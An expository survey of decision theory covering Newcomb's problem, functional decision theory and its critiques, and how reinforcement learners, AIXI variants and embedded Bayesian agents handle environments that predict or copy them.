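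A theory that tells people to choose at random can sometimes do better still. Let p be the probability that it tells someone to take both boxes, and let q(p) now be the probability that the predictor expects this. The average payoff is then:

$1,000 × p + $1,000,000 × (1 − q(p))

If q(p) = p², for example, the best value of p is 0.0005. Randomizing this slightly gives a small chance of winning the extra $1,000 and hardly affects the prediction, but the average gain over always taking one box is only 25 cents. With other predictors, randomizing would gain nothing or lose money.

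The policy-maker avoids the difficulty with Spohn's early decision because she can act before the predictor does. But her ranking does not settle what an agent in front of the boxes should do. By then, the agent's decision theory has had whatever effect it will have on the prediction, and switching theories would not change the amount of money in the boxes.

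## Functional decision theory: dependence through a shared decision procedure

Spohn's early decision and Sjölander's imposed decision theory can influence the prediction only if they come before it. Functional decision theory (FDT) has no such requirement, because it traces both the act and the prediction to the output of the agent's decision procedure, which is the same no matter where or when someone computes it.

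*Functional Decision Theory* illustrates the idea with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. Someone who sees 7336 on one can be fairly sure that the other will show the same number, although neither affects the other. This inference does not rely on any shared history, and would be just as good if humans had built one calculator and aliens the other. Both displays *subjunctively depend* on the same function, which means that if the function had a different output, both displays would be different. The colors of two calculators that both happen to be pink are not dependent in this way, because if the owner of one had bought a green calculator instead, the other would still be pink.

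We can also treat an agent's decision procedure as a function that takes the agent's beliefs, goals and observations and returns an act. A predictor that works out what this function returns is like the second calculator. Its prediction will match the act without either causing the other.

### From timeless to functional decision theory

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky set out an early version of the theory in *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010). He was responding to Nozick, who had asked one-boxers why they reject dominance in Newcomb's problem but follow it in medical cases like the smoking lesion.

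Yudkowsky's medical case involves a gene that makes people chew gum and also gives them fatal throat abscesses. Chewing gum protects against the abscesses, lowering the death rate from 99% to 89% among people with the gene and from 11% to 8% among everyone else, but gum-chewers still die more often because most of them have the gene. Before the predictor acts, even a causal decision theorist would commit to taking one box in Newcomb's problem, but would have no reason to commit to avoiding gum, because that would not change their genes. The two problems therefore differ at that stage even by the causal theorist's standards.

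Yudkowsky argues that the prediction depends on the same computation as the act, whereas the gene does not. He added nodes to Pearl's causal graphs for the outputs of abstract computations, and treated the agent's decision as one of these outputs.

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares gave the theory its present name and a general formula in 2017. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) then presented it to academic philosophers, with new cases against its rivals. The paper begins with a version of Death in Damascus in which survival is worth $1,000, fleeing costs $1 and Death's predictions are perfect. On Joyce's version of causal decision theory, the agent ends up indifferent between staying and fleeing when she is 50.05% confident of staying. If she then decides by tossing a mental coin with that bias, and Death can predict the toss too, she will pay $1 to die in Aleppo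 almost half the time. An FDT agent reasons that Death will be in whichever city her decision procedure selects, so she stays and saves the dollar.

### The procedure step by step

In the *psychological twin* version of the prisoner's dilemma, an agent and her twin sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. They know that they reason in the same way from the same considerations, but neither choice affects the other. The agent's payoffs are:

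| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Defect | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

These are the payoffs of Newcomb's problem, with cooperation in place of taking one box and the twin's cooperation in place of a full box. Lewis pointed out in 1979 that the two problems have the same structure. A causal decision theorist defects, since that pays $1,000 more whatever the twin does. Her twin reasons the same way and also defects, so each gets $1,000.

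An FDT agent takes four steps:

1. She draws a node for the output of her decision procedure, given her present beliefs, goals and observations.
2. She draws arrows from this node to everything that depends on the output, which here gives: her act ← output → twin's act.
3. She sets the node to each possible output in turn and follows the arrows. If the output is "cooperate", both cooperate and she gets $1,000,000. If it is "defect", both defect and she gets $1,000.
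4. She performs the act with the better result, so she cooperates.

The third step is an ordinary intervention in Pearl's sense, but on a different node from CDT's. CDT ranks acts by expected utility given do(act = *a*), and FDT by expected utility given do(output = *a*).

The twin need not be perfect. Suppose that her act matches the procedure's output with probability m, while the agent's own act always matches it. The expected payoffs are:

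Cooperate: m × $1,000,000

Defect: m × $1,000 + (1 − m) × $1,001,000 = (1 − m) × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Cooperating is better if m is above 0.5005, the same threshold as for the predictor's accuracy in Newcomb's problem. For that problem with a 99% accurate predictor, the four steps give the familiar expected payoffs of $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both.

An FDT agent in front of the boxes may be almost certain that it will take only the opaque box, and therefore that this box is full. It still takes only that box, because it evaluates taking both by supposing that its decision procedure returns "take both", and on that supposition the opaque box is probably empty.

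Evidential decision theory, like FDT, recommends cooperating with the twin. The two theories disagree when the act is correlated with something that does not depend on the agent's decision procedure. For example, cancer does not depend on what the smoker's procedure returns, so FDT recommends smoking. Eells has a reply for the evidential theorist in that case, so Yudkowsky and Soares rely more on an example involving a blackmail letter.

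An agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor who never lies knows whether the rumour is true, and sends her a letter asking for $1,000 only if either she has termites or she will pay on receiving the letter, but not both. Once the letter has arrived, paying would prove that there are no termites and refusing would prove that there are. Evidential decision theory therefore recommends paying, however well she knows her own desires.

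Let t be the chance of termites, and suppose that the predictor is never wrong. If the agent's procedure returns "pay", the letter comes only when there are no termites. The expected losses are:

Pay: t × $1,000,000 + (1 − t) × $1,000

Refuse: t × $1,000,000

FDT recommends refusing. CDT agrees, because paying does nothing about termites.

### An ordinary graph with an unusual node

These graphs have no loops and no arrows that run backwards in time, and Pearl's rules apply to them unchanged. In Newcomb's problem, the graph has the same shape as Spohn's, with one source for both the act and the prediction. Of the four premises that led to a contradiction, FDT gives up exogeneity, because the act now has a cause in the model, although the output of the procedure does not.

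The node itself is less ordinary, because it stands for what a function returns for a given input, which has no date or location and which nobody can alter. Spohn's decision, by contrast, is an event in someone's brain that happens at a certain time and could in principle be altered by a surgeon. Forcing down the mercury in a barometer puts it in a position it could have had anyway. But if an agent's procedure in fact returns "cooperate", setting the node to "defect" describes something impossible, like 6288 + 1048 equalling 3159.

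The correlation is also unusual because two sound calculators that keep adding the same two numbers always show the same result, so repeated trials would produce no variation to correlate. Someone can learn about one display from the other only if they don't yet know the sum. Pearl developed methods for finding causal arrows from observation and experiment, but Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that nobody has an equivalent for arrows from a mathematical fact. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) calls this the theory's biggest open problem.

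MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, distinguish two ways to read the twins' graph. Suppose the twins are programs compiled separately from the same source code. On the *physical* reading, the source code is a common cause of both compiled programs, and tampering with one leaves the other unchanged. On the *logical* reading, an intervention changes how that source code compiles everywhere, so it changes both programs. The physical graph fully explains why the twins act alike, and the logical graph adds a claim about what the agent may treat as under her control.

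### Decision rules in the graph

A *mechanised* causal graph gives each ordinary variable an extra parent, which determines how that variable responds to its other causes. For an act, this extra parent is the agent's decision rule, or policy, which specifies what the agent does for each thing it might observe. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's way of predicting depends on this rule:

act ← decision rule → predictor's rule → prediction

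The act and the prediction then determine the payoff. MacDermott and colleagues can now define all three theories by what they do to the same graph. If U is the agent's utility, the theories maximize:

EDT: E[U | act, observations]

CDT: E[U | do(act), observations]

FDT: E[U | do(decision rule)]

EDT and CDT treat the act as they did in the brain-scan graph. FDT intervenes on the rule instead, which changes both the act and the prediction.

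The last formula also leaves out the agent's observations, a feature MacDermott and colleagues call *updatelessness*. This matters when both boxes are transparent. Suppose the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box only if it expects the agent to take just that box on seeing it full. (If it forecast only the act, an agent could make every forecast wrong by taking one box only when the million was missing.) Followers of CDT and EDT take both boxes whatever they see. With a 99% accurate predictor, they average 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. An agent whose rule is to take one box if the million is there and both if it is not averages 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010. Followers of CDT and EDT would choose to commit to this rule beforehand. An updateless agent follows it without a commitment, even when it can see the million.

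Many people find it absurd to leave $1,000 in plain view. Yudkowsky and Soares answer with a case from Derek Parfit. A driver finds an agent dying in the desert and will take her to the city only if she will pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver can detect lies with 99% accuracy but cannot enforce the deal. Once the agent is safe, she gains nothing by paying, yet many people think she should. The payoffs have the same structure as in the transparent-box problem, with the rescue in place of the million. Yudkowsky and Soares recognise that the moral duty to keep a promise may explain some of the difference in people's reactions.

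FDT thus changes two things at once: it evaluates rules without using the observations, and it reads the graph logically. MacDermott and colleagues separate these changes, which gives six theories:

| | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | one box | both | cooperate |
| CDT | both | both | defect |
| FDT that uses observations | one box | both | cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | one box | one box | cooperate |
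| Updateless CDT | one box | one box | defect |
| FDT | one box | one box | cooperate |

Updateless CDT recommends one box in both versions of Newcomb's problem using only physical causes. Its users could even find the causal arrows experimentally by assigning decision rules to agents at random. Only the twin problem requires a node for a mathematical fact. Updateless EDT also recommends cooperating with the twin, and it needs only observed correlations. MacDermott and colleagues think updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, since the two seem to differ only on questionable problems such as the smoking lesion.

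A physical decision rule has the same timing problem as Spohn's early decision, since an agent who first thinks about the boxes today cannot choose the rule they had yesterday. The logical reading avoids this because a function's output does not occur at a particular time, but it requires the agent to suppose something impossible.

### Supposing that a function returns something else

Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible "if" clause a *counterpossible*, and they don't agree on how to evaluate one. Yudkowsky and Soares describe this as the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT.

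In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz argues that the gap is serious. When mathematicians suppose something false in order to refute it, they accept whatever follows, and everything follows from a contradiction. By that standard, if the procedure returned "take both", the opaque box would be empty, but it would also contain a million dollars and a round square. The agent's probabilities may also be incoherent, because it presumably stays certain of the axioms of arithmetic, which may entail that the supposition is false. Schwarz also asks whether an agent that supposes its procedure returns something different in this problem may assume that the procedure's answers to other problems stay the same. If not, the agent might choose an act because of the benefits of a different act in a different problem.

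Yudkowsky and Soares reply that mathematicians often reason sensibly about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is presumably a contradiction. They add that an FDT agent needs to answer only narrow questions, such as how a predictor's forecast would change. But a mathematician considering such a conjecture does not know whether it or its negation is contradictory, while an FDT agent may be almost certain what its procedure returns and must still be able to suppose that it returns something else.

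In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek argues that most agents can avoid needing counterpossibles. "My decision procedure" can mean the function I actually run, or whichever function I run in the situation I am imagining. On the second reading, "my procedure returns 'take both'" describes a possible situation in which I run a different function. Schwarz suggests something similar. This reading suits people, who rarely know exactly how they make decisions. But an artificial agent that can read its own source code might be certain which function it runs, and might stay certain even while supposing that its procedure returns a different output, in which case it would need counterpossibles.

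For such agents, Kocurek proposes to treat an impossible supposition as a change in what the agent's words mean. On this view, an agent that supposes a contradiction is using "not" in a non-standard way. A theorist can still describe the agent's credences with ordinary probabilities, which answers Schwarz's worry about coherence. Kocurek accepts that the proposal is incomplete, because an agent must pick a few reasonable reinterpretations from a vast number.

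The second reading works better for Newcomb's problem than for the twin case. If the agent had run a different function, a predictor who examined it would have made a different forecast. But the agent could have run a different function while her twin's stayed the same. To justify cooperating, she has to suppose that both functions change together, and the second reading gives her no reason to suppose that.

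### When do two systems run the same procedure?

MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, doubts that there is always a fact about which function a physical system computes. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. The two calculators compute different functions if foreigners read the sign as we do, but the same function if they read it the opposite way. Nothing inside the machines determines which function the foreign calculator computes.

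This example is less damaging than it looks, because both displays depend on the same sum under either description, and someone who knows the notation can infer one from the other. MacAskill's more troubling point is that, on most accounts of computation, a physical system runs very many algorithms at once. Some part of the American economy might happen to match the agent's procedure under a suitable translation. The agent would then have to suppose that the economy changes along with its choice, and this supposed change seems irrelevant to what it should do.

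In a reply to MacAskill, the AI researcher Abram Demski agrees that this is a major challenge, but argues that other theories need facts about computation too. For example, anyone who thinks that suffering depends on the computation a brain performs has to say which computation that is. His argument doesn't provide a criterion for determining which computation a physical system performs.

Even with a criterion, FDT might not recommend one box as often as its defenders would like. A predictor could do better than chance by knowing that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. Such a predictor does not run the agent's procedure or anything like it, so FDT would seem to treat the correlation as merely statistical and recommend taking both boxes. The same applies to Sjölander's predictor that relies on education. Demski is willing to accept two-boxing in some of these cases.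 MacAskill replies that the original argument for taking one box never depended on how the predictor worked.

MacAskill also describes a series of cases. In the first, there is no predictor, and a physical condition both makes people take one box and causes money to be in it, so FDT recommends taking both. In the last, a sophisticated predictor examines the condition and fills the box accordingly, so FDT recommends taking one. The predictors in between grow gradually more sophisticated, so at some point a tiny change must reverse FDT's recommendation. Demski answers that small changes can reverse the recommendation of any theory that maximizes expected utility. That is a good answer if dependence on the procedure comes in degrees. In the twin's case, the best act changes when m passes 0.5005, but the expected payoffs change smoothly. If a system either runs the procedure or does not, the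 expected payoffs jump as well, and MacAskill's objection stands.

### Choosing a known loss

MacAskill's best-known case, Bomb, has two open boxes. The right-hand box is empty and costs $100 to take. The left-hand box is free but contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death if they take it. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and put the bomb on the left only if it predicted that the agent would take the right-hand box. It made one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions, and it left a note saying it had predicted "right". The agent is alone in the universe and will never meet another predictor.

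FDT recommends taking the box with the bomb if the simulated agent also saw a bomb. If the procedure returns "left" on seeing the bomb, the agent saves $100 in all but one of 10²⁴ cases. Considered in advance, this is the better policy unless the agent would give up more than $100 × 10²⁴ = $10²⁶ to avoid burning to death. If the simulated agent saw a box without a bomb, the prediction does not depend on what the real agent does on seeing a bomb, and FDT recommends paying the $100.

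MacAskill objects that an agent who knows the state and the payoff of every act should choose the act with the highest payoff. Demski replies that the agent is like a gambler who accepts a bet with overwhelming odds in his favour, loses, and then complains that the bet was irrational. But unlike the gambler, who can no longer take back his bet, the agent can still pay $100 and live. They disagree about whether to carry out a good plan after it has failed, much like the disagreement over drinking the toxin after the money has arrived.

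In Bomb, FDT agents at least do better on average. Schwarz describes a case where even this seems false. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He believes his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather exist in misery than not at all. FDT therefore recommends having children, and he is miserable. A causal decision theorist with the same father would not have children and would be better off.

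Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends only on what the agent does or would do in that problem. Schwarz points out that a causal theorist will not count Newcomb's problem as fair, because the outcome also depends on what is already in the box. Sjölander similarly objects that Levinstein and Soares say CDT gets certain cases wrong without defining what it means for a theory to do well.

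Another way to build agents that cooperate with their twins is to change what the agents care about. Suppose a causal decision theorist values her twin's money as much as her own. If the twin cooperates, their combined payoff is $2,000,000 if she cooperates and $1,001,000 if she defects. If the twin defects, it is $1,001,000 if she cooperates and $2,000 if she defects. Cooperation is now dominant. Schwarz would build agents of this kind. They would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks such situations practically never arise.

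MacAskill prefers to apply causal decision theory (CDT) separately to acts and to character. Defecting can then be the right act even if it is best to be the sort of person who cooperates. Yudkowsky and Soares think a theory should not advise agents to stop following it, but CDT does so when an agent expects to meet predictors. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) sides with MacAskill, on the grounds that decision theory is about which decisions are wise, not which dispositions to have or how to program an AI. One reader replied that this was winning by definition.

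The essay also argues that FDT is too vague to recommend anything and that its supposed recommendations are implausible. The vagueness objection is fair when a predictor relies on nationality or a brain scan. It is weaker in Bomb, where the predictor simulated the agent, so a defender of FDT cannot easily appeal to vagueness to deny that the theory recommends taking the bomb.

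## Learning agents that model themselves as part of the environment

The agents discussed so far start with a description of the predictor. A learning agent has to discover from experience how its environment responds to it. The usual theory of such agents includes a version of the independence assumption, in which the agent is uncertain about its environment but treats its own way of choosing as outside it.

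In *reinforcement learning*, an agent repeatedly acts and then receives an observation and a numerical reward, together called a *percept*. It aims to collect as much reward as possible over time. The *history* is the record of all acts and percepts so far, and the agent's policy gives the probability of each act after each history.

### AIXI

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 as an ideal for agents of this kind. It is a mathematical definition that cannot be run as a program.

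Each of AIXI's hypotheses is an environment, which gives the probability of each possible next percept, given the history and the agent's next act. AIXI considers, roughly, every environment that a computer program could generate. Each starts with a weight of about 2⁻ᴸ, where L is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it, so ten extra bits reduce the weight by a factor of about a thousand. After each percept, AIXI uses Bayes' rule to shift weight towards the environments that gave that percept a high probability. It chooses the act that begins the plan with the highest expected reward.

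Let w(ν | h) be the weight of environment ν after history h. AIXI's probability for percept e, if it performs act a, is:

P(e | h, a) = Σ w(ν | h) × ν(e | h, a), summed over every environment ν

An environment specifies how percepts depend on acts, so it resembles one of Lewis's dependency hypotheses. As in Lewis's formula, the weights are the same for every act the agent is considering. AIXI learns from the percepts that follow its acts, but not from its choice of one act over another.

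In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call AIXI a Cartesian dualist and mention a common comparison of AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not think the game is simulating him. A real artificial agent would run on a computer inside the world it was learning about, where other systems might predict or copy it.

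An agent can have beliefs about itself and still make the assumption. Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI, is uncertain about its own policy and predicts its own acts. But its joint prior over policies and environments is the product of a separate prior over each, so its acts are evidence only about its policy.

### Environments that respond to the policy

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, examine what happens to simpler learners when the environment responds to the policy itself. In one of their examples, a company tests careful driving by having a self-driving car drive carefully on some days and aggressively on others, at random. Other drivers don't know which kind of day it is, so they treat the car the same way on both, and careful driving does well. If the company then sells thousands of cars that always drive carefully, people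 will learn that they can safely cut in front of these cars. The experiment could not show this because it measured the effect of driving carefully on particular days, not the effect of a policy of always driving carefully.

In *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues consider environments that can simulate the agent and respond to what it would do.

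The learners that Bell and colleagues study are *value-based*. Such a learner estimates how much reward follows each act, usually picks the act with the highest estimate, and occasionally tries the others. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the learner's policy but not which act the learner will draw from it. If the policy takes one box with probability p, the opaque box is full with probability p. Taking one box yields 10 if it is full and 0 if it is empty. Taking both yields 15 or 5. The average rewards are:

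One box: 10p

Both boxes: 15p + 5(1 − p) = 10p + 5

The whole policy: p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

| Probability of taking one box | Reward for one box | Reward for both | Average for the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The best policy is to always take one box. But a learner that follows this policy and occasionally tries taking both finds that taking both gives 5 more reward than taking one, so it starts taking both more often. Its average reward then falls, yet taking both still appears 5 better. The learner can settle only on always taking both, which gives half the reward of always taking one.

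Value-based learners respond to whatever correlation they observe between their acts and their rewards, so they do not necessarily follow causal decision theory. If the predictor instead forecast each act with 99% accuracy, a learner would observe average rewards of 9.9 for taking one box and 5.1 for taking both, and would learn to take one. When the predictor knows only the policy and the policy is fixed, that correlation disappears, because the policy screens off the act from the prediction, as the craving did in Eells's smoking example.

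Bell and colleagues prove that if a learner's estimates become accurate and it increasingly picks the act with the highest estimate, it can converge only to a *ratifiable* policy. A policy is ratifiable if every act it takes has the highest expected reward, given that the agent is following that policy. On any other policy, the learner's estimate for a different act would eventually exceed its estimate for an act it was taking. The result depends on continued exploration, because a learner that stopped trying to take both boxes early enough could go on taking only one indefinitely.

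If the rewards change smoothly with the policy, at least one ratifiable policy exists, but the learner may never reach it. In one version of Death in Damascus, surviving is worth 10, dying in Damascus 0 and dying in Aleppo 5. Death knows the traveller's policy, which is to flee to Aleppo with probability x, and he goes to Aleppo with the same probability. The average rewards are:

Stay: 10x

Flee: 5x + 10(1 − x) = 10 − 5x

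These are equal when x = 2/3, which is the only ratifiable policy and also the best one, with an average reward of about 6.67. An ε-greedy learner, a common type, always gives nearly all the probability to the act that currently looks best, so it cannot converge to a two-thirds chance. Bell and colleagues derive conditions on how often such a learner takes each act. These conditions imply that if the frequencies settle down while the learner keeps exploring, it must flee almost every time, which gives an average reward of about 5.

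Another common type, the softmax learner, is more likely to choose an act the better that act looks. In simulations, it reliably found the two-thirds policy if it became more decisive slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues construct a problem with three acts in which the only ratifiable policy is to take each with probability 1/3. Near this policy, the learner's updates tend to push it away, and they prove that the learner almost surely never settles on any policy.

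Infra-Bayesian learners, which use sets of probability distributions, are one response. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) treats these results as a reason to evaluate policies more directly.

### Beliefs about whole universes

Meulemans and colleagues, in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, change the agent's hypotheses. Their *embedded Bayesian agent* has a prior over universes. A universe gives a probability to every possible history, including the agent's own acts, so it describes the agent and its environment together. After each step, the agent updates on the act it performed as well as on the percept it received. If w(λ | h, a) is the weight of universe λ after history h and act a, the agent's prediction is:

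P(e | h, a) = Σ w(λ | h, a) × λ(e | h, a), summed over every universe λ

The weights now depend on the act, just as Jeffrey's formula has P(K | A) where Lewis's has P(K).

Consider two twins in a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Suppose the agent gives equal weight to two universes. In the first, each twin independently cooperates with probability 0.99, and in the second, with probability 0.01. If the agent cooperates, its credence in the first universe rises to 0.99, and its credence that the twin cooperates is 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.98. If it defects, that credence is 0.02. The expected rewards are:

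| | Weights updated on the act | Weights held at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1.96 | 1 |
| Defect | 1.04 | 2 |

An embedded agent uses the first column and cooperates. Neither twin's act affects the other's in either universe. The agent's act is informative only because the agent does not know which universe it is in, so Meulemans and colleagues call the dependence informational, not causal.

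They expect correlations like this to be common, because two AI systems may be copies of the same model, two animals may share genes, and two agents facing similar tasks may independently arrive at similar strategies. They trace the correlations to common causes, as Reichenbach's principle requires. That explanation works well for copies and relatives, but agents that find the same solution separately may share only the problem, like the calculators built by humans and aliens.

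The agents could have used the same universes with the second column's rule, which would have made them causal decision theorists. Meulemans and colleagues chose the evidential rule because it makes new forms of cooperation possible and because it matches current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily represent interventions. These are reasons to study such agents, but a causal decision theorist would not accept either as a reason to think that they choose well. Meulemans and colleagues also considered functional decision theory but set it aside because it is hard to formalise for agents that make a series of decisions.

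### Can the agent's hypotheses include the agent?

A Bayesian learner can be confident of learning the truth only if the truth is among its hypotheses. An embedded agent's prior must therefore give positive weight to the universe it inhabits, a condition known as the *grain of truth*. If this condition holds, the agent's predictions converge with probability 1 to the true universe's probabilities, even if other agents in that universe are learning too. The prior weight also limits the agent's expected total prediction error over all time, which is at most 1,000 bits if the true universe starts with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

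It is hard to ensure that an agent's prior includes the true universe, because that universe contains the agent, whose policy depends on the prior. Suppose two agents each have a list of policies the other might follow, and each calculates its best response. If the first agent's best response is missing from the second agent's list, we can add it. But this changes the second agent's beliefs, so its best response may change to one that is missing from the first agent's list. AIXI has the same difficulty. No program can compute AIXI's policy, so AIXI does not consider environments that contain another AIXI.

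Meulemans and colleagues solve this with *oracles*, imaginary devices that answer questions no ordinary program can. A reflective oracle, which Benja Fallenstein and colleagues proved in 2015 can be consistent, answers questions about how likely a program is to produce a given output, even if that program uses the same oracle. Meulemans and colleagues also construct a second kind, which answers questions about the embedded agent's own predictions. With either oracle, the agent's hypotheses include every universe that a program could generate and universes that contain agents like itself. With the second kind, agents can plan only approximately, but their planning improves over time.

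Wyeth and Hutter study what happens without an oracle. Their *joint AIXI* has one simplicity-weighted prior over sequences of acts and percepts, and it updates on its own acts, as the embedded agent does. But its policy is too hard to compute to be one of its hypotheses. It therefore isn't guaranteed to be able to learn to predict its own acts, so Wyeth and Hutter consider the worst case, in which an adversary picks the acts.

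The negative result concerns an environment that returns each act as the next percept, so the act 0 produces the percept 0 and the act 1 produces the percept 1. AIXI learns this pattern whatever the acts are. But for some sequences of acts, the probability that joint AIXI assigns to the correct next percept does not converge to 1. The probability it assigns to the entire sequence of correct percepts also shrinks to zero, whereas AIXI's stays above a fixed positive number.

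Joint AIXI's prior leaves some probability for the sequence to stop, because a program may halt or run forever without producing anything more. If we rescale the probabilities of the possible next percepts so that they add up to 1, the predictor learns every deterministic environment, whatever the agent does. The original predictor's failure in the copying environment is therefore milder than it first sounds, because its uncertainty is about whether there will be another percept, not about which percept it will be.

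Wyeth and Hutter think the positive result probably does not extend to environments with chance events, but they do not know. The troublesome sequences of acts are impossible to compute, and joint AIXI might never produce one when it chooses for itself, so the negative result does not establish that the agent would behave badly. They regard a version of AIXI with a reflective oracle as an excellent approach, partly because a program can approximate one such oracle more and more closely. Its main limitation, in their view, is that it still assumes unlimited computing power.

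### Learning to cooperate with a copy

In the example with two universes, the agent begins with a strong belief that it and its twin are alike. Meulemans and colleagues also describe agents that have to learn this. Two identical agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and each cares only about the current round. Each begins with credence α that the other is an exact copy and credence 1 − α that the other's policy is an independent draw from the same prior over policies.

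Cooperating always lowers the agent's payoff by 1, and the other player's cooperation always raises it by 2. If the agent has credence β that the other player is a copy of itself, cooperating raises the probability that the other player cooperates by β. Cooperating is therefore better when 2β is greater than 1, that is, when β is greater than one half.

Now let m be the prior probability that a policy would defect in every round so far, given that the other player did too. After nothing but mutual defection, Bayes' rule gives:

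β = α / (α + (1 − α) × m)

For illustration, suppose that α is 0.2 and m falls as follows:

| Rounds of mutual defection | m | Credence that the other is a copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.56 |

The agents defect for three rounds. As their actions keep matching, each gradually becomes convinced that the other is a copy, and they cooperate from the fourth round on. If m never fell below 0.25, they would defect forever, even though they are identical.

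Both outcomes are *subjective embedded equilibria*. In such an equilibrium, each agent's policy is best given its own beliefs, including those about how the other agents' actions correlate with its own, and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs. Meulemans and colleagues prove that embedded agents in a repeated game come arbitrarily close to a subjective embedded equilibrium if their priors satisfy the grain-of-truth condition and give every possible history a positive probability.

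In an *embedded equilibrium*, agents share a probability distribution over the universes that nature or a designer allows, instead of each holding private beliefs about untaken acts. Each agent uses this distribution to work out what the others would do if it took an act that it never takes. Agents that all have the same mixture of universes come to behave almost as they would in an embedded equilibrium.

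Mutual cooperation between twins can be an embedded equilibrium, but it is never a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's policy must be best with the other policies held fixed. Whether it is an embedded equilibrium depends on the shared distribution. If the twins' acts are independent under that distribution and the other twin cooperates with probability c, defecting is worth 3c + (1 − c) = 1 + 2c and cooperating is worth 2, so mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium when c is above one half. The definition takes the correlation as given and does not settle which correlation an agent ought to believe in.

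### Why simple universes contain similar agents

Meulemans and colleagues propose deriving the correlation from AIXI's existing preference for simple hypotheses. Suppose that a program for an agent's policy takes 1,000 bits. Describing the policies in a universe with two unrelated agents of this complexity takes about 2,000 bits, while a universe with two copies of one agent takes about 1,000, plus a short instruction to use the policy twice. A prior that favours short programs therefore assigns far more probability to the universe with copies.

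They measure the link between a policy π and an environment ν by

log₂ [ w(π and ν) / (w(π) × w(ν)) ]

This quantity is zero when the prior treats the two as independent. For the copies it is roughly 1,000 + 1,000 − 1,000 = 1,000 bits. They prove that a simplicity prior of this kind never makes policy and environment independent, whatever programming language we use to measure length, and that the dependence can be arbitrarily strong for some pairs.

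This partly answers MacAskill's question about when two systems run the same procedure. The embedded agent does not need a yes-or-no answer, because similarity comes in degrees. Two systems are more similar the shorter a joint description of them is compared with two separate ones. But how much shorter it is depends on the programming language used for the descriptions, and no language is uniquely correct.

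The theorem also doesn't establish how much the link affects decisions. It shows that some policies and environments are strongly linked, but an agent's credence in having a copy may still be too low for it to cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that a strongly linked prior can even lead to exactly the same predictions as an independent one.

### Does the agent still need causes?

A conventional agent can also learn to cooperate if it has a false belief about causation. Meulemans and colleagues give such an agent the hypothesis that the environment copies its act, so that cooperating makes the other player cooperate. This is much as Price's one-boxer draws a causal arrow from act to prediction. If the hypothesis has the same prior α as the earlier copy hypothesis, the agent learns to cooperate under the same condition. Meulemans and colleagues find their own version easier to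 justify, because a universe with two identical agents is simple, while an environment that copies the agent's act looks ad hoc.

We cannot distinguish these two descriptions by their probabilities alone. If we average the two universes from the twin example into one, every history keeps the same probability, and the twin cooperates with probability 0.98 if the agent cooperates and 0.02 if the agent defects. A causal theorist who holds the weights of the universes fixed recommends defecting when there are two universes, but the same rule recommends cooperating when there is only one, because there are no weights to hold fixed. The evidential rule gives the same recommendation either way, just as Jeffrey's formula does not depend on how we divide up the states.

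In repeated games, Meulemans and colleagues rule out the merged universe by requiring that the players act independently within each universe, which is a causal assumption. They drop this requirement in their more general setting, and find that embedded and conventional agents have mathematically the same subjective equilibria there.

Wyeth and Hutter describe an agent between the two, which has joint hypotheses about acts and percepts but updates their weights only on percepts. They remark that it seems to give some weight to both causal and evidential decision theory. This is partly because some hypotheses in the merged universe already contain the correlation.

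An embedded agent with joint beliefs about its actions and its environment can therefore decide without reasoning about causation, so it needs neither backward causal arrows nor the impossible suppositions of functional decision theory. But it can have the same problem as evidential decision theory. It may give up smoking because not smoking is evidence of good health, even when smoking does not cause disease, unless learning about itself removes the correlation, as Eells hoped.

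### Acts the agent is certain it will not take

An agent that learns about itself faces a different problem. Jeffrey's formula is undefined for an act with probability zero, so Meulemans and colleagues require every history to have positive probability, a condition they call a *grain of uncertainty*. An agent can meet this condition by giving a little weight to a universe in which everything happens at random. But as the agent learns its own policy, its credence that it will act otherwise may approach zero, and the value it assigns to those other acts then depends on increasingly improbable possibilities.

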